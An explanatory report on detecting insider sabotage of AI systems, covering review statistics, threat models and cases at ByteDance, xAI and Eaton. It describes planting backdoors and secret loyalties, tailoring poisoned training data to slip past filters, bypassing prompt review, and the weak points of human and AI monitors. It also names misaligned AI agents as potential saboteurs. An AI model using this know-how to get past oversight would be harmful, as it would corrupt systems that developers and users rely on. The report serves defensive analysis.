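# How well code review and honesty testing detect deliberate sabotage by AI developers

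## Terms and measures for judging a sabotage check

Sabotage is a deliberate, concealed act that makes a system fail or behave against its owner's wishes. In security, an insider is someone whose job gives them legitimate access to the system they harm. AI companies have to give many engineers and researchers such access, because building a model requires working with its code, its training data or its weights (the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds). A sabotage check is meant to reveal a flaw that one engineer among thousands has planted and hidden.

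An employer can check for sabotage by inspecting the work or by examining the person who did it. In code review, a colleague reads each proposed software change before the company accepts it. Auditors can also examine a dataset, a piece of research or a finished model. To examine the person, an employer can use a polygraph, an interview or an integrity test, which is a written questionnaire meant to predict theft, dishonesty or other misconduct at work. Any of these checks can miss a saboteur or wrongly flag an honest person. Saboteurs are presumably rare, so even a check that is usually right can flag more honest people than saboteurs.

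### Where a change enters an AI system

Most changes begin when an engineer edits a copy of the company's shared code and submits the edit. A colleague reads and approves it, and software then merges it and builds the program that runs. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, part of a security standard for software supply chains, classifies an authorised person who introduces an unauthorised change as an insider threat. SLSA prescribes review by two parties before any change is merged, to guard against malicious code submitted through the normal process.

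Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its code review in a 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. People review code before it enters the shared codebases, and a Claude model also checks proposed changes for common errors, obvious security flaws and mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its actual effect. These reviews cover the large majority of nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure but only some research code, so a script that a researcher writes for a single experiment may go unreviewed.

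Carefully reading the source code also does not guarantee that the running program was built from it. SLSA gives the example of an on-call engineer who uses their access to a build machine to alter a build in progress. The standard's main remedy is a signed record of where each package came from, which other software checks against the expected origin.

Training data is harder to read. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy study of tampering with AI systems, distinguishes two kinds. Pre-training data is the largely public text from which a model first learns, and an outsider can poison it by publishing malicious text where the company will collect it. Post-training data consists of the examples and ratings that shape the model's behavior afterwards. Most of it is private, so an attacker usually needs inside access, and Banerjee and Aarne think it likely that companies vet it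 less strictly than public text. Pre-training sets can contain trillions of tokens (fragments of words), so companies screen them with automated filters, and an insider could replace a filter with a less accurate version. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve any change to a dataset or a filter.

During the training run, an insider could alter the settings, introduce a bug into the training software, or change the weights directly. Developers save snapshots of the model as they go and record its error at each one, so crude damage to the weights shows up as a sudden jump in error. Subtler tampering is harder to rule out because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed reference copy to compare them with.

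Once training ends, the company has an approved copy of the weights to compare against. It can compute a digital fingerprint of that copy and check that the model it serves to users still matches, which guards against someone swapping in a different model. Evaluators also test the finished model's behaviour. The deployment settings come last, and they include the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. A new prompt changes the product's behaviour without any new training, and a malicious one could contain the trigger for a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input or condition switches on. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorise each release of a model, with a log of who approved it. However, colleagues do line-by-line review mainly at the code stage.

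### Bugs, negligence, unauthorised changes and sabotage

Suppose a login routine is missing a check, so an attacker can get in without a password. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker can use. If the programmer overlooked the check, it is an accidental bug. If the programmer knew that company rules required a test of the login code and skipped it to meet a deadline, it is negligence. If the programmer left the check out on purpose and hid the fact, it is sabotage. An unauthorised change is one that its author had no permission to make, or that bypassed the required approval. Such a change may be open and well meant, as when an engineer repairs a failing service at night without waiting for a reviewer.

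Sabotage can therefore pass every official approval, and an unauthorised change can be harmless. The missing check looks the same whether the author left it out deliberately or by mistake, because the code doesn't record what the author knew or intended. A reviewer who notices the gap and only asks for a correction has stopped the flaw but hasn't detected the saboteur, who can try again. Honesty tests, by contrast, may cast suspicion on a person without showing which of that person's many changes is the sabotage.

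Authors use the term "sabotage" differently. Banerjee and Aarne use it only for attacks that make a model less capable, and call planted malicious behaviour "subversion". The broader meaning of "sabotage" covers both, including a secret loyalty, which is a model's hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group.

### Sensitivity, false positives and base rates

Three proportions describe how a check performs in a given workplace. Sensitivity is the share of real sabotage, or of real deceivers, that the check flags. The false-positive rate is the share of honest changes, or of honest people, that it flags. The base rate is the share of sabotaged changes, or of saboteurs, among everything or everyone checked. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review of lie detection for the US government, uses the same quantities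 and requires first defining what the check is supposed to find. If a reviewer escalates a suspicious change that turns out to contain an honest mistake, the company benefits from the catch, but the flag is a false positive in a test for sabotage.

Most checks give a degree of suspicion, so someone must choose the threshold for raising a flag. A lower threshold catches more of the guilty but also flags more of the innocent. In an illustrative example from the National Research Council, a test with a high threshold catches 50% of deceivers and flags 12% of truthful people. Lowering the threshold on the same test raises those figures to 88% and 50%.

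Researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to compare checks without choosing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it is the chance that the check rates a randomly chosen guilty case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect check scores 1. The illustrative test above has an AUROC of 0.8, so given one deceptive and one truthful person, it would pick out the deceptive one eight times in ten. *Research sabotage in ML codebases* reports an AUROC of 0.77 for its best auditor of tampered research code.

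The percentage of correct verdicts is a poor guide to whether a check catches saboteurs. In a company of 2,000 people with 2 saboteurs, a check that declares everyone honest is right 99.9% of the time but catches neither saboteur.

An AUROC does not tell a manager how many innocent people will come under suspicion, because it takes no account of how rare the guilty are. The number that does is the count of false alarms per detection, which the National Research Council calls the false positive index:

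**false alarms per detection = false-positive rate × (1 − base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate)**

The number of false alarms per detection is the fraction of all cases that are innocent and flagged, divided by the fraction that are guilty and flagged. The size of the company or codebase cancels out. The chance that a flagged case is guilty is 1 ÷ (1 + false alarms per detection).

### Two invented examples

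Both of the following cases are invented, and so is every number in them.

If a company of 2,000 people has 2 saboteurs, the base rate is 1 in 1,000. Suppose everyone takes a test that catches 80% of saboteurs and flags 10% of honest staff. On average, it will catch 1.6 saboteurs and flag about 200 of the 1,998 honest employees, which is about 125 false alarms per detection (0.10 × 0.999 ÷ (0.80 × 0.001)). A person who fails this test has less than a 1% chance of being a saboteur.

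The same company makes 100,000 code changes a year, of which 5 are sabotaged. Reviewers catch half of the sabotaged changes and escalate 1% of the honest ones. Each year, they detect 2.5 sabotaged changes and raise about 1,000 false alarms, or about 400 per detection. The other 2.5 sabotaged changes go into the product.

By this measure code review is more than three times worse than the test of staff, but the staff test's alarms are more serious. A thousand escalated changes a year is about four per working day, and a second engineer may be able to settle each one by reading it. A second reading of the test answers will not clear two hundred employees suspected of sabotage, so the company must either investigate them all or delay the careers of people who have done nothing wrong.

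The accuracy assumed for the staff test is, if anything, too high. In the National Research Council's table, a test with an AUROC of 0.90 produces 208 false alarms per detection at the same sensitivity and base rate.

In the first example, perfect sensitivity would reduce the number of false alarms per detection only from 125 to 100. Cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 1% would reduce it to about 12, as would a tenfold rise in the number of saboteurs. The most practical improvement is to test fewer people, chosen because they could have caused a known incident. If one of ten employees must have damaged a particular file, the base rate is 1 in 10 and the same test gives about one false alarm per detection. Testing suspects about a known event is called a specific-incident test, whereas screening means testing everyone when no particular incident is under investigation. Across the range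 of tests that the National Research Council considered, the base rate mattered far more than either the accuracy of the test or the threshold.

Nobody knows the base rate. An employer can estimate the false-positive rate fairly well from the overall share of changes or staff that a check flags, since nearly all of them are honest. Sensitivity is much harder to estimate from ordinary records, because they don't include the sabotage that a check missed.

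A low base rate may also reduce sensitivity, which the formula treats as fixed. Anthropic's evidence on this concerns sabotage by an AI system, not by staff. Users of Claude Code, its programming agent, usually have to review any command outside their approved list before it runs. Anthropic judges this review weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because users grow less careful when the overwhelming majority of reviews turn up nothing malicious. Anthropic also uses a Claude model to check a sample of the agent's work for misbehaviour. This monitor raises on the order of 10,000 flags a week before another model removes the common kinds of false positive. A human reviewer who had to read all of them would be unlikely to stay alert for long.

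### Why planted flaws differ from accidental ones

Few cases of sabotage are known, and detection rates for ordinary bugs are a weak substitute. Reviewers who find most accidental security flaws may not find most planted ones, because a saboteur, unlike someone who makes a mistake, chooses the flaw knowing how it will be checked.

Another invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Reviewers catch 90% of simple flaws and 10% of subtle ones, and four in five accidental flaws are simple, so their measured detection rate on accidental flaws is 74%. A saboteur who knows what the reviewers tend to overlook plants only subtle flaws, and the same reviewers, with no loss of skill, catch 10% of those.

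Insiders have other advantages. They may know which colleague reads quickly and which week is busiest, and they can supply an innocent explanation in advance. Banerjee and Aarne point out that inside access also lets an attacker study the company's training-data filters and write poisoned examples to suit them. An attacker can also compensate for blocked attempts by making more of them. In their example, a filter removes 99.9% of the poisoned text from a training set of 100 trillion tokens, but an attacker could still succeed by planting 287 million poisoned tokens, about 0.0003% of the set. Repeated attempts can also defeat code review if reviewers take each flaw they find for an honest mistake. With a sensitivity of 50% and independent reviews, three attempts give a saboteur a seven in eight chance of getting at least one flaw through.

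Planted flaws may sometimes be easier to catch than accidental ones. A planted flaw has to be useful to someone, and if a change's effect doesn't fit its stated purpose, the reviewer has a clue that many accidental flaws don't provide. Only tests with deliberately hidden flaws can show how much this helps. The National Research Council makes the same point about airport X-ray machines, which might look accurate in trials where nobody had tried to disguise a weapon. Inspectors can correct a false alarm by opening the bag, but nothing corrects the error when a dangerous bag passes.

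Banerjee and Aarne recommend testing data filters by planting samples already known to be malicious and checking whether the filters stop them. This measures a filter's sensitivity, but only for the kinds of poisoned data that the defenders thought to plant.

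## Who could sabotage an AI system from the inside

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want and how they could do it. An employer needs one before choosing a check. Vetting job applicants, for example, won't stop an engineer who turns against the company three years after joining. Researchers have published several threat models that cover insiders at AI companies, and they agree that insiders are dangerous. But the most detailed of these studies are about theft, and there is little evidence on how often an insider would attempt sabotage.

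### The AI Integrity report

Banerjee and Aarne wrote their study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, because they thought industry and government had paid much less attention to secret changes to a model than to outages or theft. Companies work hard to keep their systems running because outages cost them money, and they have begun to protect model weights from theft.

Sabotage in the study's narrow sense, a loss of capability or efficiency, should be fairly easy to catch because performance tests would reveal it. The mildest form of subversion is a systematic political bias, which evaluators can find by asking the model repeatedly about sensitive topics. Backdoors are harder to find because they can stay inactive during testing. Attackers are already technically able to plant them. The most severe form is a sophisticated secret loyalty. A model with such a loyalty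 would need no trigger and would work out for itself how to advance the attacker's interests in each new situation. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the capabilities for this but might acquire them in the near future.

They rank nation-states as the likeliest attackers, because states have the money, the motive and a record of sabotaging nuclear and industrial equipment. They call both insiders and terrorist organisations "moderately likely" to attack, but expect terrorists to succeed less often than states. The remaining attacker is a misaligned AI agent, which pursues goals its developers did not intend. These categories overlap. If a foreign intelligence service recruits an employee, the attacker is both a state and an insider, so the lower rating for insiders does not mean that states would not use them.

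Banerjee and Aarne leave out bugs planted in the training software to slow a company's progress, although they consider such attacks "quite plausible", especially during an AI race between the United States and China. This exclusion matters a great deal for code review because colleagues read changes to training software line by line. The study's main concern is poisoned data, which code reviewers may never see. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) covers more of these attacks. Its threat model includes a "rogue human or AI model" that corrupts the training code or the automated evaluators that grade a model during training.

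### RAND's insider categories

Much of this work builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND, an American research organisation, published in 2024. It lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including five under human intelligence: "bribes and cooperation", "extortion", "candidate placement" (getting the attacker's own person hired), "organizational leverage attacks" and "organizationally approved access".

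Bribery, extortion and placement all start with an outsider who needs someone inside, but an employee can also act alone. RAND's study ranks attackers by their resources on five levels and puts disgruntled employees on the third, alongside cybercrime syndicates, because defending against either takes a similar investment. A disgruntled employee has far less money and expertise than a syndicate but already has the access that the syndicate would have to gain.

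RAND also defines five matching security levels. Level 2 protects against most opportunistic professional hackers, but its threat model excludes insiders, even though they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. At Level 3, the company has an insider-threat programme, gives fewer people access to the weights and requires several people to authorise sensitive actions.

The 2024 study excluded data poisoning and other tampering from its scope, so only some of its advice applies to sabotage. Giving fewer people access helps against both theft and sabotage, but making the weights harder to copy doesn't stop an engineer who sabotages the system without stealing anything.

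RAND has since applied the framework to the methods and know-how behind AI models, in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Its list of human-intelligence attacks also includes seduction, former employees and elicitation (drawing secrets out of someone in conversation). Participants in the study's workshop consistently treated human intelligence as the highest-priority threat, but they were discussing leaks, not sabotage. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal that follows on from the 2024 study, also aims to protect against "malicious modification, and sabotage", and includes personnel security among the needs. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have begun to turn the highest level into a standard, starting with requirements that take years to plan, such as buildings and hardware.

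### Four kinds of insider

Banerjee and Aarne describe insiders as foreign recruits, ideologues or people with personal grievances, and discuss executives separately. The last column of the table is inferred from how each group would have to act.

| Insider | Motive | Access | What they risk | First check they would probably meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited employee | Money, fear of blackmail, or loyalty to a foreign state | Their own job's, with expert direction from outside | Prosecution for espionage | Vetting for a planted applicant; review of code or data for a later recruit |
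| Aggrieved employee | Revenge | Their own job's, plus any left over from earlier roles | Dismissal, a lawsuit, possible prosecution | A worried colleague or manager, then code review |
| Ideologue | A cause that they put above the company | Their own job's | The same, though they may accept the price | Vetting if their views are public; otherwise code review |
| Executive | Power or personal gain | Broad, with authority to override controls | Their position and reputation, possible prosecution | Approval by a subordinate |

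The recruited employee is probably the most dangerous of the three who lack executive power. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, argue that insiders can do the most harm when a capable organisation, such as an intelligence agency, recruits and directs them. They use "insider" only for someone who betrays the organisation's trust. The paper is mainly about the risk from AI systems that organisations trust as they would an employee, but it starts from what security practitioners have learned about people.

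In most cases known to investigators, insiders developed hostile intentions only after they joined. *I'm Sorry Dave* therefore separates "pre-trust" measures, such as checking an applicant's identity and history, from "in-trust" measures, which continue for as long as the person has access. In-trust measures include software that looks for unusual activity and confidential channels for reporting a colleague who is behaving oddly. If AI companies resemble the organisations in these cases, vetting applicants will miss most saboteurs. However, the known cases may exaggerate this pattern, because an agent trained by a foreign service to infiltrate a company may be better at staying hidden than an employee who becomes bitter.

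*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that AI companies vet staff for financial trouble, foreign contacts, criminal history, drug use, gaps in employment and behaviour on social media. Debts and foreign contacts mainly help identify people whom outsiders could recruit, while social media may reveal people with ideological motives. None of these checks would predict a grievance that develops after the vetting, such as when the company cancels someone's project.

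According to Martin and Mercer, even established personnel security methods have limited evidence behind them, and practitioners are still looking for reliable signs that someone is becoming a risk. Narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with a slightly higher risk of insider behaviour, but nearly everyone with those traits would still be innocent. Employees who change roles often keep their old permissions, a problem known as privilege creep. AI companies can remove those permissions to limit the damage any insider can do, without having to identify the insider.

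The legal risk also varies by type of insider. Banerjee and Aarne expect severe penalties to deter some insiders, and the law is clearest for someone working for a foreign government, whom the Economic Espionage Act plainly covers. Prosecutors would probably charge others under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested that law against an employee who subverts a model through access the company gave them, so the deterrent may be weaker for a lone employee with a grievance. An ideologue may consider the cause worth a prison sentence. They may also be scrupulously honest in everything else, in which case an integrity test would be a poor way to find them.

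Seniority does not reliably indicate how much danger an insider poses, because junior researchers and engineers handle training data and weights directly and their actions attract less attention than an executive's. They may also be able to hide sabotage from a careful reader. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which an AI judge failed to filter out poisoned training examples even though it had information about how the attack worked and what behaviour it would produce.

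### Executives and the limits of review by subordinates

The case for worrying about executives is that anyone who controlled the loyalties of a company's models could gain a great deal of power if those models suddenly became much more capable. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a chief executive could use a secretly loyal model to sway policy and public debate, or to run autonomous agents that pursue private interests. Few internal controls would stop this, because senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the review process itself.

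*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, names an AI company executive as a possible "principal", the person or organisation whose interests a disloyal model would advance. It contrasts secret loyalties with open ones, such as instructions that a company publishes about how its model should behave. Critics, customers and regulators can object to a loyalty only if they know about it, so the paper calls for technical ways to detect secret ones. According to the paper, defenders have an advantage because each loyalty serves a specific principal. Auditors can at least list the possible principals, including the company's executives.

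Code review works only if the reviewer is free to reject a change. Rejecting the chief executive's change is riskier for an engineer than rejecting a colleague's, because the engineer could lose their job. The executive can also choose the reviewer, or say that the reason for the change is confidential. A second approval adds little if both reviewers report to the person who wants the change. Honesty testing has the same weakness, because management decides who takes the test and what happens to anyone who fails.

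Some defences against junior insiders could make sabotage by an executive easier. Banerjee and Aarne recommend dividing the work on data filters between teams so that no single insider understands the whole system, but they acknowledge that this concentrates power in the few people who still do. An engineer who sees only one part of the system is unlikely to recognise that an order from above serves an improper purpose.

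Banerjee and Aarne cite the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as precedents. These cases show that leaders can deceive outsiders for years while employees carry on working. Volkswagen is the closest parallel, since its cars contained software that reduced emissions when it detected an official test. But that deception helped Volkswagen sell cars. A model secretly loyal to a company's chief executive would act against the company as well as its customers, so the directors and shareholders would have a reason to stop it that Volkswagen's lacked.

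Unlike a junior engineer, a chief executive would probably need help to sabotage a model, because few chief executives could alter its training themselves. Each helper could become a witness, though the executive might avoid this risk by misleading them about the purpose of the work, or by giving the work to an AI agent instead. The obvious safeguard is a reviewer whom the executive cannot dismiss, such as an outside auditor who reports to the board.

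### Why sabotage a model instead of stealing it?

Someone who wants money usually has more reason to steal a model's weights than to sabotage the model, because a thief can sell or use the weights, while sabotage leaves nothing to sell. Banerjee and Aarne leave criminal gangs off their list of main attackers because ransomware and theft pay better and take less skill. They consider one way to profit from sabotage, in which an attacker biases a model that financial firms use and then bets on the resulting price movements. They reject it as too difficult and unpredictable to be worth the risk.

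Publicly known insider cases also seem to involve theft more often than sabotage. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US government research programme on backdoors, mostly cites cases of stolen secrets when it discusses insiders at AI companies. In one, prosecutors charged a Google employee with stealing trade secrets, and in another, Yahoo accused an engineer of taking source code. The report's example of sabotage is an intern who allegedly tampered with model training.

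Other motives favour sabotage over theft. Someone seeking revenge wants the damage itself. An ideologue who thinks a model is dangerous would only spread the danger by stealing it. A foreign state might want both, because theft gives it a copy of a rival's model but leaves the rival with the original. Subversion can also be worth more than a single theft. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a compromised coding model that writes subtly vulnerable software for thousands of organisations, so that an intelligence agency would not have to break into each one. An employee who takes a bribe will steal or sabotage, depending on what the person paying wants.

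For a state, poisoning public text from outside is cheaper than recruiting an employee. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher poisoned DeepSeek's R1 model this way in 2025 by planting text in public code repositories. But an outside attacker lacks control, because the company's filters may remove the text, or training on it may not have the intended effect. An insider is worth the extra risk only to an attacker who needs more precision than poisoning public text allows.

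Banerjee and Aarne accept part of the sceptical case in a footnote, agreeing that attackers are unlikely to invest heavily in degrading models at current levels of capability. They see no urgent race between the United States and China, and AI is not yet essential to weapons development. They say states have historically saved sabotage for targets of that importance, citing the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme. They expect AI to become as important before long and recommend preparing early. Military interest can apparently grow quickly, since by their figures the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. However, their concession covers attacks by states, and an employee with a grudge could have a motive for sabotage without an arms race.

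### How likely is insider sabotage?

Banerjee and Aarne don't attach a number or a time period to "moderately likely". They reach this judgement by weighing the deterrent effect of prosecution against the insider's access and knowledge, rather than by counting incidents. Their reasoning supports the claim that an insider who tried would have a good chance of success, but it is little help in estimating how many would try.

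The expert opinion RAND collected has a similar limit. The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk and deserve significant effort. But the study's numerical scores estimate whether a single operation could succeed, and the experts' opinions on human-intelligence attacks varied widely. The study also puts disgruntled employees in the same level as other attackers, and its score for each attack is based on the attacker at that level who is most capable of it, which may well be a criminal syndicate.

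*GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026), a plan for guarding against untrustworthy AI systems inside a company, says that fewer than 0.1% of human employees are insider threats. In a company of 2,000 people, that is fewer than two. The roadmap uses the figure as a rough contrast with AI agents, all of which might be untrustworthy at once, and gives no lower limit. Insider threats also include people who steal data. If only one in ten insider threats intended sabotage, the base rate of saboteurs would be at most 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the hypothetical staff test would produce about 1,250 false alarms per detection, up from 125 at a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

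A company can face a substantial risk of sabotage even if each employee is unlikely to attempt it. If each of 2,000 employees independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting sabotage in any year, the chance of at least one attempt within five years is 63%. If each employee's annual chance is 1 in 100,000, the five-year chance is just under 10%. Both rates are invented, and the published evidence is too weak to choose between them.

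The short public record of sabotage may not include every case. *I'm Sorry Dave* warns that organisations tend to underestimate insider activity because they take a lack of known cases as proof that there are none. However, a lack of known cases is not evidence of hidden ones, because a company whose saboteurs went undetected would have the same record as a company with none. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites a deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, but such behaviour does not show that anyone planted it.

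Red-team exercises, in which experts attack a system with its owner's permission, could provide better evidence on how easily an insider would succeed. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to fund them. The exercises would be modelled on Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 Defense Department exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and infrastructure, and found the defences inadequate. At AI companies, intelligence agencies would try to break into the infrastructure. Private security firms would try to corrupt a model, starting with full access and knowledge of the defences and losing some of these advantages in each later round. The results would show how much protection a company needs to reliably stop an attack.

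The firms would work on a replica of the training system, since corrupting a real training run could waste millions of dollars. Banerjee and Aarne are not sure that a replica is realistic enough. They propose starting with one or two volunteer companies and perhaps making the exercises compulsory by the third year for developers with large federal contracts. The organisers would know about every planted flaw, so they could directly measure the share that a check catches. They would not learn how many employees would ever attempt sabotage, and they would learn little about executives unless someone played a chief executive who orders a reviewer to approve a change.

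## Insider changes at ByteDance, xAI and Eaton

Real incidents are the other source of evidence on how sabotage is discovered. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, accused an intern of sabotaging its model training in 2024. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, someone twice changed the Grok chatbot's instructions without approval in 2025. Eaton, a power management company, is outside the AI industry, but its former developer Davis Lu is the only person in these cases known to have been convicted. Nothing public suggests that a code reviewer discovered any of the changes.

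### ByteDance and the training code

ByteDance alleges that Tian Keyu, a doctoral student interning in its commercial products and technology department, attacked his own team's research project in June and July 2024. Marketing-Interactive's *ByteDance sues former intern for US$1.1m over code attack on model training* reports that the company told staff he wrote and modified code to disrupt the project's training tasks because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. If the allegation is true, he probably didn't have to break into anything, since an intern on the project would normally have access to its code.

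ByteDance dismissed the intern in August, between one and three months after the alleged tampering began. It reported him to his university and, according to Xu (2024) in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*, to two industry alliances against corporate fraud. The case attracted wide public attention only in October, when posts about it spread on Chinese social media. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) describes posts claiming that a trainee had injected code into a cluster of GPUs, the processors used for training, and then sat through meetings about the damage while pretending to know nothing. Other rumours claimed that the tampering affected more than 8,000 GPUs and caused tens of millions of dollars in losses.

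ByteDance confirmed the dismissal on 19 October but called those figures "seriously exaggerated". It said the interference had not affected its commercial projects, its online business or its large models. It then sued Tian for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, and a Beijing court accepted the case on 25 November. TechNode reported that legal experts had told Chinese media the sum was in line with ByteDance's direct losses, including wasted computing power. Even this sum is large for damage to one research project. Mo and Goh reported for Reuters that Chinese companies rarely sue interns or demand so much from them.

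Tian has reportedly denied the tampering throughout and blamed another intern. ByteDance at first left the matter to his university, and company insiders gave his denials as a reason it later sued him. No ruling appears to be public as of October 2026, so the claims against him remain allegations.

ByteDance does not seem to have explained what first revealed the tampering. A colleague may have read the code, or someone may have investigated why training runs kept failing, and these possibilities have very different implications for code review. This was also a research project, and its code may have had less review than production code would, as is the case at Anthropic.

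The dispute over who was responsible shows that a company can be sure someone tampered with its code and still have trouble proving who. An honesty test would be most useful once the employer has narrowed the suspects to two or three people, because the base rate of guilt among them is high.

Tian would not have stood out for poor performance. In December 2024, an image-generation paper with him as first author won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Yicai Global reported that the paper came from Peking University and the ByteDance department that accused him.

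### xAI and the Grok prompt

Grok answers questions on Musk's social network X, and its system prompt shapes every answer. In February 2025, users who read the prompt found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) reports the explanation of xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, who said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone to confirm it, thinking it "would help", and that the company reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. Babuschkin said the system was working as it should, but members of the public caught the change after it had gone live.

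If Babuschkin's account is right, this was an unauthorised change but not sabotage, because the employee meant to help and left the instruction where anyone could read it.

The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May 2025. Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about baseball, video games or a streaming service. Users posted screenshots, and xAI made fixes the same day. By Thursday the replies had largely stopped, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). xAI publicly explained the incident late on Thursday, nearly two days after the change.

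xAI's statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, is the clearest admission by an AI company in these cases that a change had bypassed its reviewers: "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident." xAI promised extra checks to prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review, which implies that at least one employee had been able to. It also set up a 24-hour monitoring team and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub.

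The sensitivity of a review process is the share of sabotaged changes that go through review multiplied by the share of those that reviewers catch. As a hypothetical example, if reviewers would catch 90% of the sabotage they read but saboteurs bypass them half the time, the process catches only 45%. A company may therefore gain more by closing a bypass than by training its reviewers. xAI had a warning in February, when an employee changed the prompt without anyone's confirmation, and three months later someone was able to do it again.

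Publishing the prompts lets outsiders review them, but outsiders can read only the published copy. Someone who can change the live prompt without approval might leave that copy unchanged. To rule this out, xAI would have to check automatically that the two copies match, much as SLSA recommends checking where a software package came from.

Nobody has established that the May change was sabotage. xAI did not name the person responsible, give a motive or explain how they got around the review. VentureBeat left open whether it was a political stunt, a protest by a disgruntled employee or a failed experiment. When users asked, Grok generated replies blaming a "rogue employee", but these are not evidence of who edited its prompt. To count as sabotage, the change must also have gone against the owner's wishes. xAI said the change violated its policies and core values, although the Associated Press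 noted that the replies it produced echoed views Musk had often expressed.

Whoever made the change was also careless. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, asked Grok about a photo from a dog show during the incident and got the same kind of answer. She concluded that someone had hard-coded the response and that a mistake made it appear far more often than intended. If the instruction had affected only questions about South Africa, users might have taken much longer to notice it or attributed the answers to the model's training.

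### Davis Lu's kill switch at Eaton

Lu worked as a software developer for a company based in Beachwood, Ohio. Prosecutors did not name the company, but The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) identified it as Eaton, citing Cleveland.com. The dates below come mostly from two U.S. Department of Justice announcements, *Software developer charged with damaging the computer system of a Cleveland company* and *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*.

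| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2007 | Lu joins the company |
| 2018 | A reorganisation reduces his responsibilities and system access, and he begins sabotaging its systems |
| 4 August 2019 | Servers crash and employees can't log in; the company investigates and finds unauthorised code |
| 9 September 2019 | The company tells Lu to hand in his laptop; his kill switch locks out thousands of users |
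| October 2019 | His employment ends |
| April 2021 | Police or federal agents arrest him on a charge of damaging protected computers |
| March 2025 | A jury convicts him |
| 21 August 2025 | A judge sentences him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release |

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* explains how the code worked. One part kept starting new threads (tasks a program runs side by side) without ending the old ones, until the server crashed or froze. Another deleted colleagues' profile files. The kill switch checked whether Lu's account was still active in the company's user directory and locked everyone out if it was not. He named it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory".

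The company started investigating because its servers had crashed. If Lu began in 2018, he had been sabotaging its systems for at least seven months by then. The investigators found the code behind the crash and other code that deleted profile files, but they evidently did not find or disarm the kill switch, because it went off five weeks later. Disabling Lu's account, a standard precaution against a suspected insider, triggered it. An employer that finds one piece of sabotage therefore has reason to search everything else the suspect has written before confronting them.

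A colleague who read the function named after Lu's initials would have had an obvious reason to ask about it. Either nobody read it or nobody asked, but the announcements do not mention a review process, so the case is not a fair test of code review. It does show how investigators can establish intent, which code alone rarely reveals. Lu had searched the internet for ways to gain extra privileges, hide running processes and delete files quickly, and he deleted encrypted data from his laptop on the day he had to return it. This evidence helped show that the crashes were deliberate, but investigators looked for it only after the damage had led them to him.

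Prosecutors said Eaton lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Lu was sentenced six years after the crash, so anyone compiling court cases before then would have had to treat him as a suspect or leave him out.

### CERT's studies of insider sabotage

Lu closely resembles the insiders described more than a decade earlier in *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005). The study, by the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, examined sabotage in sectors such as banking, energy and defence between 1996 and 2002. The researchers used investigators' files, court records and interviews to trace each case back from the damage to the moment the insider first had the idea.

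Digital Insurance's *Profile of the Insider* reports that 86% of the 49 insiders held technical jobs and 59% had already left the organisation when they attacked. A negative event at work had triggered most of the attacks, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2005). FCW's *Revenge of the nerds* (2005) reports that nearly all the insiders had received administrator or other privileged access when they were hired. Fewer than a third had an arrest record, so most would have passed a criminal background check.

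An investigation can fail to identify a saboteur even when the damage is obvious. In one of these cases, an application developer logged in with a former colleague's password three weeks after the company laid him off, put pornographic images on its website and emailed customers their own usernames and passwords. The company investigated but did not identify him. Six weeks later he got in again, reset all the network passwords and changed 4,000 prices.

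Of the 150 insider computer crimes that CERT studied, 54 (36%) were sabotage cases, which Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak analysed in *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (2008).

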